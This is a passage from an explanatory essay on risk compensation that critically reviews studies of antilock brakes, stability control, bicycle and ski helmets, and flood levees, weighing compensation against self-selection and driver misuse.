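In 1985 and 1986 the team studied how the taxis were driven, using observers and accelerometers (which record how sharply a car speeds up or slows down). Extremely hard braking was more common in the taxis with ABS. Their drivers also went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and didn't look as far ahead. They had more "traffic conflicts", situations in which someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. The team identified six ways drivers compensated. One was driving inattentively because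 they felt safer, which resembles automation complacency more than a deliberate choice to take risks.

Later writers have summarized the accident results differently. Pfafferott, in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design*, a paper from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, takes them to mean that drivers with ABS had somewhat more accidents, and thinks Wilde's theory explains this well. Evans reports no overall difference in crash rates, but says the crashes ABS seemed to cause were milder than those it prevented, so the total harm probably fell. This is hard to reconcile with Vrolix's statement that severity did not differ. The writers agree only that the number of accidents did not clearly fall.

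If engineers expected 10% to 15% fewer accidents and the taxis had no fewer, the offset was about 100%, as Wilde would predict. This figure is very uncertain, partly because the German forecast was for severe crashes and the taxi company's records covered accidents of all kinds. Accident counts also vary a good deal by chance. If the two groups drove equally far, each would need roughly 700 accidents for a 10% difference between them to be statistically significant. A study can therefore easily miss a modest benefit.

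The changes in driving are better evidence of compensation than the accident totals, because they show how drivers might have offset the brakes' safety benefit. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the faster drivers had chosen the better brakes. But the team observed driving two years or more after the main accident period, so it could not link particular habits to particular accidents. Taxi drivers are also unusual because they earn more if they finish a trip sooner, and they drive enough to learn what their brakes can do.

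In *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, Sagberg and colleagues (1997) studied only the behaviour of Norwegian taxi drivers. They filmed traffic on the way to Oslo airport and matched the recordings of 213 taxis to questionnaires that the drivers completed on arrival. Drivers with ABS stayed 2.2 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without it. At 80 km/h, that is 49 metres instead of 62. Drivers need much of that distance to react, and ABS does not shorten their reaction time.

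The Oslo drivers with ABS did not drive faster, possibly because dense traffic held everyone to the same speed. They changed lanes less often and were less likely to wear a seat belt. Other differences between the drivers or their cars could explain both results, as well as the shorter gaps, because nobody had assigned the taxis at random. Sagberg and colleagues concluded that their results supported their initial hypothesis that drivers compensate more for ABS, which prevents accidents, than for airbags, which only reduce injuries.

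### Ordinary drivers

Most motorists have less reason than a taxi driver to hurry and less practice with hard braking. In a Canadian experiment by Grant and Smiley, described by Vrolix, 81 people drove on a closed course. Those who had learned about the benefits of ABS and practised with it drove faster round a curve, accelerated harder, and braked later and more forcefully than a comparison group that had conventional brakes and received no explanation. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the brakes from the effect of being told how good they are. It shows how people may behave just after a demonstration.

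NHTSA studied whether people behave this way in everyday driving. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, lent each driver one of six instrumented cars for two months. Each driver had ABS for one month and conventional brakes for the other, so the study could compare the same person's driving with and without ABS. The instruments recorded speed, acceleration, steering, following distance, lane changes and overtaking.

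None of these measures differed significantly between the two months. They did differ between drivers of different ages, so they were sensitive enough to detect some real differences in driving. The drivers knew in both months that they were being recorded, which could have discouraged the risk-taking that the experiment was meant to detect. A month may also be too short for a driver to discover what ABS can do, because the system activates only during very hard braking or on a slippery road.

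A roadside study avoids the problem of drivers knowing they are being watched. For the 2001 report, Mazzae and colleagues measured the speed of passing cars at several sites in Ohio with a laser gun, filmed the number plates and used them to look up which cars had ABS. Cars with ABS went slightly faster on average at every site, but the difference was never statistically significant. Drivers of newer cars went faster whether or not the cars had ABS.

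Mazzae and colleagues concluded that drivers do not compensate for ABS in real traffic, and that compensation therefore cannot explain the extra crashes in cars with ABS. The second conclusion is too strong. The roadside study measured only speed, so it would have missed a change like that of the Oslo taxi drivers, who followed other cars more closely but drove no faster. A few drivers who respond to ABS by cornering much too fast could also add noticeably to the number of deaths with little effect on average speed. The two NHTSA studies are still good evidence against a large response by most drivers.

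### Crash statistics

To measure the effect on crashes, Evans compared seven General Motors models whose 1991 versions had no ABS and whose 1992 versions had it as standard equipment. Buyers of the 1992 cars got ABS whether they wanted it or not. In Texas, the 1992 cars had 579 crashes on wet roads and 3,118 on dry ones, while the 1991 cars had 1,219 and 4,865. The ratio of wet to dry crashes was 26% lower for the cars with ABS.

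Some of this difference was unrelated to brakes. The 1992 cars were newer, and many were not yet on the road in the first months of the period, so they missed some of the bad weather. The same ratio fell by 10% between the 1991 and 1992 versions of other models. After correcting for this, Evans estimated a reduction of 18% in Texas and 10% across five states. The table gives his main results and a dry-road result from an earlier paper by Evans and Gerrish, as described by Vrolix.

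| Type of crash | Change in risk with ABS | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| On a wet road, relative to a dry road | -10% | 3 |
| Hitting a pedestrian, relative to other crashes | -22% | 11 |
| Overturning, relative to other crashes | +39% | 16 |
| Running into the car ahead, wet road | -32% | 8 |
| Being hit from behind, wet road | +30% | 14 |
| Running into a moving car ahead, dry road | +23% | 15 |

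Results less than about two standard errors from zero could easily be due to chance, so the reduction on wet roads is well supported, but the increase in rear-end crashes on dry roads is only suggestive. The first three rows show changes relative to other crashes. If ABS prevented a tenth of those other crashes, a 39% relative increase in overturning would mean an actual increase of about 25% (1.39 × 0.9 = 1.25).

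On wet roads, drivers with ABS ran into other cars less often but other drivers ran into them more often, and the net change was close to zero. This offset need not involve risk compensation, because a car that stops unusually quickly is more likely to be hit by a following car with ordinary brakes, even if both drivers behave as they always have. Evans and Gerrish thought that drivers with ABS might be following more closely or driving faster on dry roads, as the taxi studies would suggest.

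*Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Antilock Brake Systems for Passenger Cars* (Kahane, 1994) compared cars with ABS to similar cars without it. On wet roads, the cars with ABS had 24% fewer fatal crashes involving other vehicles. But they had 28% more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road.

Farmer and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1997. According to Vrolix, General Motors cars with ABS were involved in fewer crashes that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles, but in 24% more crashes that killed their own occupants. Peltzman had reported the reverse. Fewer deaths outside the car do not rule out compensation, because ABS, unlike a padded dashboard, can save a pedestrian's life by helping the driver stop or steer away. They do make it unlikely that drivers became reckless enough to cancel the benefit to people outside the car.

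The bad result for occupants faded within a few years. In 1995, Hertz and colleagues at NHTSA estimated that ABS increased fatal rollovers by 60% and fatal sideways impacts with fixed objects by 91%. By 2000, with newer cars and improved methods, they found that ABS reduced most types of crash, including crashes where a car ran off the road. The only statistically significant increase in fatal crashes that remained was in rollovers of light trucks and vans. In 2001, Farmer repeated his earlier comparison using crashes from 1996 to 1998. Cars with ABS still had fewer crashes that killed people in other vehicles, and no longer had more crashes that killed their own occupants.

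Not every later study had the same result. Vrolix describes an Australian analysis by Delaney and Newstead (2004) in which cars with ABS were 36% more likely to run off the road, enough to cancel out a reduction in collisions with other vehicles. Their data covered 1987 to 1998, which included many of the early years of ABS.

Insurance claims also suggest little overall gain. Evans cites a Canadian study in which ABS reduced the number of claims by 9% but increased the average cost of a claim by 10%, which leaves the total cost of claims almost unchanged (0.91 × 1.10 = 1.00).

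### Who bought the cars

These disappointing results may partly reflect who chose cars with ABS. Pfafferott describes a German ranking of 70 types of car by accident rate, in which many of the cars with the highest rates were fast, sporty and had excellent safety equipment. If people who like to drive fast also buy the best brakes, comparing owners will make the brakes look worse than they are.

*A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents* (Broughton and Baughan, 2000) used questionnaires sent to 80,000 British car owners. About 21,000 usable replies came back, describing 1,684 accidents. Drivers with ABS reported about 10% fewer accidents than other drivers, but they were also more likely to be middle-aged men, and their cars had larger engines and covered more miles. After allowing for these and other factors, the reduction was only about 3%, and the true figure could plausibly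 have been anywhere from 12% fewer accidents to 7% more.

In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Mannering, Maheshri and Winston (2006) used data on individual American drivers instead of state or national totals. They found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire airbags and ABS, so simply comparing drivers with and without the devices would make the devices look more effective than they are. After accounting for this, they found that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggest that drivers traded the added safety for faster trips.

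Data on individuals improve on state totals, which can't show whether the people who crash are the people who bought the device. But Mannering and colleagues infer the faster trips from the fact that crashes did not fall, and drivers who use ABS badly would produce the same result. Misuse is a less likely explanation for airbags, which need no skill from the driver, so the fact that injuries did not fall fits compensation better there. But the Oslo study, which was designed to detect changes in behaviour, lent more support to compensation for ABS than for airbags.

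Differences between people who buy cars with ABS and people who don't cannot explain the Munich results, because drivers there were assigned to taxis at random. Such differences also cannot easily explain the extra deaths in American cars. Evans and Farmer both studied models in which ABS went from unavailable to standard within a year or two, and the sort of person who buys a Chevrolet Cavalier is unlikely to have changed much in that time.

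### Wrong use of the brakes

Drivers may also have failed to benefit from ABS because they didn't know how to use it. In a national telephone survey for NHTSA in 1998, most people had heard of ABS, but many did not know what it did, when it worked or whether their own car had it. Many misunderstood what they felt through the pedal when the system came on, and some of their reactions would have been dangerous. For example, a driver who thinks a shuddering pedal means a fault may take his foot off the brake when he most needs to keep it there.

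The British survey supports this explanation. Among drivers with ABS, those who knew more about the system reported fewer accidents. Men aged up to 55, who knew the most about ABS, had about 16% fewer accidents with it. Older men had about 10% more accidents with ABS, and women, who knew the least about it, had about 18% more, although these two increases could be due to chance.

The best-informed drivers had the fewest accidents, which fits poorly with the compensation theory, because drivers who understand what their brakes can do should be best placed to exploit them. But knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, since well-informed older men still reported more accidents with ABS than without it, and well-informed women reported about the same number either way. People who read up on their brakes may also be careful in other ways, in which case the knowledge itself did not prevent the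 accidents.

Another form of misuse could explain why drivers left the road. When a frightened driver brakes hard and wrenches the steering wheel, a car without ABS usually keeps going straight because its front wheels have locked. A car with ABS turns, so it misses the obstacle but leaves the road and perhaps hits a tree or rolls over. This would lead to fewer collisions with other road users and more single-car crashes, which is what Kahane and Farmer found.

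NHTSA tested the steering explanation in a driving simulator and on wet and dry test tracks by confronting drivers with a sudden obstacle. Drivers braked and steered at the same time, and some steered too sharply, but few left the road as a result. ABS clearly reduced crashes on wet surfaces. These results make the steering explanation less likely but don't rule it out, because the tests could not reproduce every road and speed at which people die.

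### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control (ESC) uses much of the same hardware as ABS but does not require the driver to brake. It compares the direction the driver is steering with the way the car is turning. If the car begins to skid, the system brakes individual wheels to bring it back on course. Like automatic emergency braking, it activates on its own, and the driver rarely notices.

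ESC has been far more successful than ABS. In a 2010 study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, Farmer estimated that ESC reduced a car's risk of being in a fatal crash by about a third, and its risk of being in a fatal single-vehicle crash by about half. German insurers have estimated that ESC could prevent 35% to 40% of fatal accidents, so the American result is only slightly below what engineers might have hoped for. If drivers had compensated by taking much more risk, the gap would have been much bigger.

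Supporters of the compensation theory can point out that, by Hedlund's first condition, a driver who never feels ESC working has little reason to corner faster. But ESC also requires no skill, so drivers cannot misuse it by pumping a pedal or letting go too early. It also acts directly on skids, which cause many of the crashes in which a car leaves the road. The contrast with ABS therefore fits both explanations. A better test would be a device that drivers notice but cannot misuse. The airbag comes close, but the results for it are mixed.

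### Which explanation fits best

Compensation best explains the behaviour of the taxi drivers. The Munich drivers who were randomly assigned ABS took more risks, and the Oslo drivers with ABS followed other vehicles more closely. Both groups knew their cars well and had a reason to hurry. Most private motorists had less to gain, and many did not know whether they had ABS. That would explain why NHTSA found no significant change in how they drove.

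Drivers' inexperience with antilock brakes is a more likely explanation than risk compensation for the extra deaths in American cars during the first half of the 1990s, although nobody has shown which mistakes caused them. The problem faded over time, as one would expect if drivers were learning to use ABS properly. If compensation had been responsible, the problem should have persisted or grown as drivers learned how much the new brakes allowed them to do. Improvements to the brakes may also have helped, and some of the original increase may have been chance.

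In the early years of ABS, Evans's feedback parameter was close to -1 in several studies. Among private motorists, risk compensation probably explains only a small part of that figure.

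## Bicycle, ski and sports helmets

Cyclists can feel their helmets throughout the ride and need little skill to wear them. Helmets therefore avoid two problems with antilock brakes, which many drivers did not know they had or did not know how to use. But helmets do not prevent crashes, so on Elvik's view they should lead to less risk compensation than better brakes do.

Arguments about helmets often conflate three claims. The first is that people take more risk when they wear a helmet. The second is that drivers take more risk near a cyclist who wears one, which offsets some of the helmet's protection. The third, made by opponents of compulsory helmets, is that helmet laws change who rides a bicycle, which can alter injury rates even if nobody on the road behaves differently. A study that supports one of these claims may be irrelevant to the others.

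Self-selection also complicates most of the research, because cyclists usually decide for themselves whether to wear a helmet. If careful people are more likely to wear one, helmeted cyclists will look cautious even if the helmet makes each of them a little bolder. Self-selection can also have the opposite effect. In a Norwegian survey of about 1,500 cyclists, people who intended to ride fast seemed to wear helmets for that reason, so a simple comparison of speeds could wrongly suggest that helmets made them ride faster.

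### Speed on everyday rides

Schleinitz, Petzoldt and Gehlert (2018), in *Risk compensation?*, recorded the everyday journeys of cyclists in and around Chemnitz, Germany. They fitted each bicycle with a speed sensor and two cameras, one filming the rider's face, and collected data for four weeks. They analysed 3,416 trips by 76 people, 48 of whom rode electric bicycles.

The riders wore helmets on 56% of their trips. Schleinitz and colleagues found no significant link between helmets and speed (p = 0.07) after allowing for trip length, type of bicycle, age, sex and differences between individual riders. Before those adjustments, riders averaged 16.1 km/h with a helmet and 15.0 km/h without one, as risk compensation would predict. But the trips with helmets were also longer, averaging 4.5 km against 2.7 km, and people ride faster on long trips, perhaps because they meet fewer junctions and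 less traffic outside the city.

This result is less clear than it sounds. Schleinitz and colleagues' model let the effect of a helmet vary with the trip and the rider, so the figure they tested, an extra 1.24 km/h, applies to a woman aged zero on a trip of no length. For riders of average age on a trip of average length, wearing a helmet was associated in the same model with riding about 1.2 km/h faster for a man on an ordinary bicycle and about 0.5 km/h slower for a woman on an electric one. Averaged over all riders, the increase is about 0.4 km/h, or less than 3%. Even the difference for men is doubtful, because when the researchers analysed trips with and without helmets separately, men's speed advantage over women was smaller with helmets rather than larger.

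The study deals with self-selection partly by comparing the same person's trips with and without a helmet. That comparison depends mostly on the riders who wore a helmet on only some trips, about two-fifths of the total, and it can't show why they wore one on a particular day. The volunteers may also have been unusually careful, since observers in 2015 saw helmets on only 18% of German cyclists.

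A trial in Bordeaux seemed to avoid the problem of self-selection. In *Investigating Helmet Promotion for Cyclists*, Constant, Messiah and colleagues (2012) recruited bicycle borrowers who did not normally wear a helmet. They randomly assigned them to receive a helmet, information about helmets, both or neither, then observed them on video. In a later analysis of the same trial, men with helmets averaged 19.2 km/h and men without them 16.8 km/h. The difference appeared only in places where cyclists generally rode slowly, and there was no difference among women.

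The Bordeaux riders who received helmets were chosen at random, but they decided for themselves whether to wear them, and most did not. Men who planned to ride fast may have been more likely to wear one. Comparing speeds across the four groups as assigned would have avoided this problem, but with so few people wearing helmets, it might have missed a real effect.

### Taking the helmet off

*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) describes three Norwegian experiments that dealt with self-selection more directly, because each cyclist rode both with and without a helmet. In the first, 35 people in Oslo rode 400 metres downhill. Those who used their own helmets rode more slowly and felt less safe without them, while people who did not usually wear one rode no differently. The second, in which 27 people all steered with one hand, had the same result.

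The Norwegian researchers took this as support for risk compensation. Esmaeilikia and colleagues reject that interpretation, arguing that the theory predicts people will speed up when they put a helmet on, not slow down when they take it off. Their reading of the theory is too strict, because a person who rides faster with a helmet than without one is taking more risk with it, whichever ride came first.

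Regular wearers may simply feel uneasy without something they are used to, which is a better reason for doubt. If they had learned over months to ride faster because of the helmet, people new to helmets should also ride faster once they got used to them. The third experiment, published in 2018, gave such people time to get used to a helmet and randomized the order of the rides, but they still did not slow down when they took it off.

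### Helmets and imaginary balloons

The best-known evidence that helmets encourage risk comes from an experiment that involved no cycling. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) tested whether protective equipment makes people bolder even when they don't think of it as protection. Hedlund's first condition, that the user notices the measure, implies that it should not.

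Gamble and Walker randomly gave 80 people either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap and told them it held an eye tracker. The participants then inflated 30 balloons on a computer screen. Each button press added imaginary money, but a balloon could burst on any press from the first to the 128th, and participants then lost the money for that balloon. On balloons that did not burst, people in helmets pressed 40.4 times on average and people in caps 31.1 times. The helmet group also scored higher on a thrill-seeking questionnaire, but the two groups were equally anxious. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously reminded people of safety.

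Random assignment rules out self-selection, but a higher score in this game doesn't necessarily indicate recklessness. The best strategy is to stop after 64 presses, so both groups were too cautious. Someone who always stopped at 40 would earn, on average, about 17% more than someone who always stopped at 31.

Radun and Lajunen (2018), in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, object that the experimenters knew the study's purpose and who was wearing what. The experimenters spent some time adjusting the headgear and could have unintentionally conveyed their expectations. The published paper also did not explain how the participants were recruited. If they were students at the same university, they might have heard about its well-publicized helmet research. Radun and Lajunen also find it odd that the helmet had a larger effect on the questionnaire, which measures a personality trait,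 than on the game.

A German team tried to replicate the finding with 40 people and a different game. In Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019), *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, participants repeatedly chose between two gambles with the same average payoff. The riskier one paid either 11 cents or nothing, and the safest alternative paid 5 or 6 cents. The helmet group did not make riskier choices in general and scored no higher for thrill-seeking. But they chose the riskier gamble about half the time whatever the alternative was, while the control group tended to avoid it when the other payoff was nearly certain, choosing it 26% of the time against the safest alternative, compared with 49% for the helmet group.

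Schmidt and colleagues also recorded electrical activity in the brain and found that a rhythm they associate with self-control was weaker in the helmet group. They concluded that helmets make people indifferent to risk. Their data give this explanation little support, because the strength of the rhythm was unrelated to how often a person chose the riskier gamble. The control group had no cap or helmet over the electrodes, so discomfort or distraction could have caused the difference. The replication failed on the main result, but it used a different game, which makes it a weaker test than an exact repeat.

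### Counting the studies

Esmaeilikia and colleagues searched for every published study of whether cyclists who wear helmets behave more riskily. Of the 23 they found, 18 did not support the idea, three were mixed and two supported it. In ten of the studies, helmet wearers behaved more safely than non-wearers. Both supportive studies came from Walker's laboratory. One was the balloon experiment and the other measured the behaviour of drivers, not cyclists, so the researchers found no clearly supportive study of how helmeted cyclists ride on the road.

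The count of 18 studies against compensation and two for it still overstates the evidence against it, because many of the 18 did not test it. In a survey of 112,843 schoolchildren from several countries, those who did not wear helmets scored 31.5% higher on a scale that combined drinking, smoking, truancy and bullying. Helmets don't prevent bullying, so the likely explanation is that better-behaved children tend to wear them. The survey is good evidence of self-selection, but it can't show whether a given child rides differently with a helmet on. Only the three Norwegian experiments compared the same cyclists with and without a helmet.

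Police and hospital records are also limited because they include only people who crashed. Among 22,814 Spanish cyclists in injury crashes, those who had committed a traffic violation were less likely to be wearing a helmet, but those who had been riding too fast were about as likely as anyone else. Among 6,745 Australian cyclists hit by motor vehicles, those without helmets were more likely to have been drinking or to have ignored a traffic signal, but less likely to be on fast roads. Helmet wearers evidently obey the law more, but they do not avoid every danger.

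Esmaeilikia and colleagues infer from the safer behaviour of helmet wearers that helmets probably protect people even better than earlier studies suggested. This does not follow if careful people are more likely to wear helmets, because their caution would have prevented some crashes even without helmets.

### Motorcyclists, children and skiers

Evidence from motorcycling points more towards compensation. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, a study of Israeli police records, cites research in which motorcyclists who wore helmets tended to speed, even after the researchers controlled for each rider's awareness of the risks. It also cites a study in which cyclists who always wore a helmet reported more risky situations than those who never did. Motorcyclists may have more opportunity to compensate than cyclists, because they can go faster by opening the throttle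 instead of pedalling harder. But riders who like speed may also be more likely to buy a helmet, as in the Norwegian survey of cyclists.

Experiments with children avoid that problem because the researchers decide who wears what. In one, cited by Gamble and Walker, Barbara Morrongiello and colleagues had children run an obstacle course with and without safety gear and concluded that the gear can lead children to take more risks. Based on Hedlund's conditions, we would expect more compensation there than on an adult's ride to work, because running faster is fun and the children are free to do it.

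The timing of skiers' decisions to wear helmets can mislead researchers. Schmidt and colleagues recall that helmet sales in Germany rose steeply after a ski collision in which a well-known politician, who was wearing a helmet, survived and the other person, who had none, died. Skiers who bought a helmet that winter had just been reminded that skiing can kill. The news might have made them ski more carefully, which could hide any extra risk they took because of the helmet.

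### Drivers who pass closer

In 2007 Ian Walker published an experiment on whether drivers compensate for a cyclist's helmet. He rode around Salisbury and Bristol in England, with and without a helmet and at set distances from the kerb, while hidden sensors measured how much room drivers left when they overtook him. Because he made all the rides himself, differences between people who wear helmets and people who don't could not affect the result.

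Drivers passed Walker 2,355 times and came 8.5 cm closer on average when he wore a helmet. He suggested that drivers saw less danger in passing a helmeted cyclist. If so, they took more risk because the cyclist wore a helmet, and the cyclist bore the consequences, as in Adams's example of the truck driver.

Olivier and Walter (2013), in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, reanalysed Walker's data. The difference in passing distance shrank to 5.8 cm but remained statistically significant after they adjusted for vehicle size, city and Walker's distance from the kerb. They then tested whether drivers were more likely to pass within one metre, a common minimum in road-safety advice, when he wore a helmet. The table gives their counts and the percentages calculated from them.

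| Room left by the driver | With helmet | Without helmet |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.75 m | 7 (0.6%) | 6 (0.5%) |
| 0.75 to 1 m | 53 (4.6%) | 43 (3.6%) |
| 1 to 1.5 m | 524 (45.6%) | 469 (38.9%) |
| 1.5 to 2 m | 455 (39.6%) | 508 (42.1%) |
| Over 2 m | 110 (9.6%) | 180 (14.9%) |

Drivers passed within a metre 5.2% of the time when Walker wore a helmet and 4.1% of the time when he did not. This difference was not statistically significant, and most of the shift in passing distance was among drivers who left more than a metre. Olivier and Walter concluded that wearing a helmet is not associated with close passing.

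Olivier and Walter's data do not justify such a firm conclusion. Only 109 drivers came within a metre, so the estimate is imprecise. After adjustment, the odds of a close pass could plausibly have been from 24% lower to 68% higher with a helmet than without one. When they set the limit at 1.5 or 2 metres, the helmet made a statistically significant difference.

They also argue that Walker's large sample made a false positive more likely. They drew smaller samples from his data and found that the effect was often no longer significant. But the significance threshold sets the false positive rate, whatever the sample size. A larger sample only makes small effects easier to detect, and discarding most of the data will make almost any small effect lose significance.

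The more serious weakness is that Walker was the only rider and knew what he expected to find. Radun and Lajunen point out that he might have unknowingly looked over his shoulder more often without a helmet, and that drivers might then have left more room in case he was about to turn. A better test would have used several riders who did not know the experiment's purpose.

Even if the effect is real, it is small. Drivers left Walker about 28 cm more room when he rode 25 cm from the kerb than when he rode 1.25 metres from it. That difference is nearly five times the adjusted effect of the helmet. The experiment did not measure collisions, so its results can't be used to calculate how much of a helmet's benefit drivers might offset.

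### Helmet laws and who rides

A helmet law reduces self-selection because it also makes people who would not have chosen a helmet wear one. In New South Wales, Australia, 25% of cyclists aged 16 and over wore a helmet in 1990, before the law, and 77% did in 1991. Esmaeilikia and colleagues left the New South Wales study out of their count because it was not peer-reviewed, but they report that slightly more cyclists obeyed the traffic rules in 1991 than in 1990. If helmets made people ride recklessly, such a sudden increase in helmet wearing should have led fewer cyclists to obey the rules.

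However, some people may stop cycling when they have to wear a helmet, so a comparison of cyclists before and after a law may involve different groups. If those who quit in New South Wales were the ones who cared least about rules, the remaining cyclists would have looked more law-abiding as a group even if none of them changed their behaviour.

A change in who rides can also look like risk compensation. Suppose 10,000 people cycle in a city and 100 of them injure their heads each year. A helmet law then leads 2,000 of them to stop cycling, mostly occasional riders with half the average risk. They would have had 10 of the injuries, so the total would fall to 90 even if helmets had no effect. But the injury rate among cyclists would rise from 1% to about 1.1%, even though the remaining 8,000 ride the same way as before.

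Researchers disagree about how much helmet laws reduce cycling. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of meta-analyses, reports that ridership may fall after a law but does not necessarily stay lower for long, and that other factors matter much more to people deciding whether to cycle. If many people did give up cycling for good, their loss of exercise would be a harmful effect of the law, but not risk compensation. Some opponents of helmet laws consider that loss a greater harm than the head injuries prevented.

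The same review finds that the protective effect of helmets against head injury tends to be larger where they are compulsory. If the apparent benefit came mainly from careful people choosing to wear helmets, it should be smaller where everyone has to wear one.

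## Flood levees and the building behind them

Flood protection can change what a whole town does, whereas a cyclist who rides faster because of a helmet mainly endangers himself. A levee is a bank of earth or a wall that keeps a river off the land beside it. Once it has stopped the small floods that used to come every few years, developers build houses behind it, families buy them, and the council approves more. Eventually a flood rises over the levee and ruins far more property than the old floods did. Geographers call this the levee effect. Failures become rarer but more damaging, as they do when a company gives more important work to a more reliable AI system.

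Fan (2025), in *Levees and levies*, estimates that 21.3 million people and $2.85 trillion worth of property are behind American levees.

### How growth uses up the protection

Suppose a town has $100 million of property on low ground that has a 1 in 20 chance of flooding each year. For simplicity, assume that any flood destroys all the property. The expected damage is then $5 million a year. A new levee cuts the chance of a flood to 1 in 100.

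| | Yearly chance of a flood | Property at risk | Expected yearly damage | Cost of one flood | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 1 in 20 | $100 million | $5 million | $100 million | |
| Levee, no new building | 1 in 100 | $100 million | $1 million | $100 million | 0% |
| Levee, some new building | 1 in 100 | $300 million | $3 million | $300 million | 50% |
| Levee, much new building | 1 in 100 | $500 million | $5 million | $500 million | 100% |

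When the property behind the levee reaches $500 million, expected damage is back at $5 million a year, and a single flood costs five times as much as before. The town may be worse off even though the average damage is the same, because one large loss is harder to recover from than several smaller ones. Private insurers have long avoided flood cover partly because so many claims arrive at once, as Longenecker explains in *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses* (2019). Hurricane Katrina left the federal flood insurance programme nearly $17 billion in debt.

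The levee also makes people less likely to experience the floods that might make them cautious. Over a 30-year mortgage, it lowers the chance of at least one flood from 79% to 26%, so most households will pay off their homes without seeing a flood.

However, the town might have grown without a levee. If it would have reached $200 million of property anyway, expected damage would have been $10 million a year with no levee and $2 million with a levee but no extra building. With the levee and $500 million of property, expected damage is $5 million. In that case the levee would have halved the damage, and the extra building would have offset $3 million of the $8 million reduction, or 37.5% instead of 100%. To measure the levee effect, researchers have to work out how much of the building the levee caused.

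The same problem affects claims about the damage levees prevent. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds many of them, estimated that levees in the central United States prevented about $110 billion of damage in 2011. If some of the buildings are there only because of the levees, such a figure includes savings on property that would otherwise have stood on drier ground.

### From Gilbert White to Hurricane Katrina

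The American geographer Gilbert White started the argument with his 1942 dissertation, published as *Human Adjustment to Floods* (White, 1945). He wrote, "Floods are 'acts of God,' but flood losses are largely acts of man." He complained that the federal government encouraged people to keep building on floodplains by paying for flood protection and disaster relief without asking whether the land was a sensible place to build.

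The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers later credited White's dissertation with showing that protective works can increase damage by attracting development. White himself was less sure. He suspected that reservoirs and deepened channels attracted building, though he admitted the evidence was "meager", and levees did not seem to him to change urban land use much. He objected to levees mainly because a town suffers the maximum loss when a flood overtops them, whereas a reservoir that is too small still holds back some of the water. He even gave New Orleans, where people went about their business with the river high above the streets, as an example of wise adjustment to floods.

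By the late 1950s White had stronger evidence from a study he and his colleagues made of building on urban floodplains across the country, partly from aerial photographs. According to Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, they found that average yearly losses had kept rising about as fast as before, although the government had spent $4 billion on flood protection since 1936. Some developers started building before work on the protection had begun. White's group called the Corps, "against its inclinations", one of the country's major real estate developers.

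Longenecker traces the term "levee effect" to the geographer Ian Burton, who used it in 1962 to describe how farmers who felt secure behind a levee went on to cultivate the unprotected strip between the levee and the river. Tobin gave the term its present, slightly different meaning in 1995. He argued that a levee gives people a false sense of security, so they prepare less and build more, and a flood that overtops the levee can then cost more than it would have without the levee. He acknowledged that nobody had yet examined the effect comprehensively.

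Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. In *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, Burby (2006) blamed the scale of the losses on a "safe development paradox", in which the federal government had greatly increased the potential for catastrophe by trying to make hazardous areas safer. He also described a "local government paradox", in which residents suffer most in a disaster, yet their local officials do too little to limit the danger. A likely reason is that a new suburb brings in taxes at once, while the flood may come decades after the officials have left. Burby thought good local planning could still reduce the losses.

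We can't tell from national totals whether he was right about the cause. Knox et al. (2022) report that American flood losses were 2.5 times as high in the second half of the twentieth century, despite billions of dollars spent on protection. But the country also had many more people and buildings by then. Longenecker cites research by Downton and Pielke that found losses rose over time but stayed flat relative to growth in property value.

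### How much building a levee causes

A 1996 master's thesis by McMaster, which Longenecker describes, was an early attempt to separate a levee's effect on building from ordinary growth. McMaster counted building permits in three Midwestern towns with levees and two without. In Chesterfield, Missouri, permits for new construction rose from 3.6 to 9.5 a year after the town strengthened its levee in 1983. In the two towns without levees, people built little or nothing on the floodplain. These are small numbers from a few towns, and a town that expects to grow has more reason to strengthen its levee.

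Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, found that new levees increased the rate of home building behind them by more than 50%. The effect lasted for decades but weakened over time. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change behind new levees with the change in places that had none. Suppose building rose from 10 homes a year to 24 behind a new levee, and from 10 to 16 in similar places without one. This suggests that the protected area would have reached 16 anyway, so the levee raised the rate from 16 to 24, an increase of half.

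The method assumes that protected and unprotected places would have grown similarly without the levee. It can also exaggerate the effect if the levee draws builders away from the unprotected places used for comparison. Some of that movement might reduce the danger, since a house behind a levee is usually safer than one on open floodplain.

A 50% increase in building would cancel only a small part of a good levee's benefit. Suppose there are 1,000 similar homes behind a levee and builders would have added 20 a year without it. If they add 30 instead, there will be 1,900 homes after thirty years rather than 1,600. If the levee makes floods one-fifth as likely, the extra homes offset about 5% of the reduction in expected damage. Even on land that was empty to begin with, the same 50% increase offsets only 12.5%. With a weak levee that only halves the chance of a flood, it offsets 50% on empty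 land.

These offsets count only the number of homes. They would be higher if the new houses were more expensive or if shops and factories followed. Flooding from an overtopped levee can also damage each building more than an ordinary flood would. UC Davis describes a study of the Sny levee, near Hannibal, Missouri, which prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year. But for up to a third of the homes behind it, the risk of damage was higher than it would have been with no levee, because a levee failure is so catastrophic. This added risk is not risk compensation, since it would exist even if nobody had built anything new.

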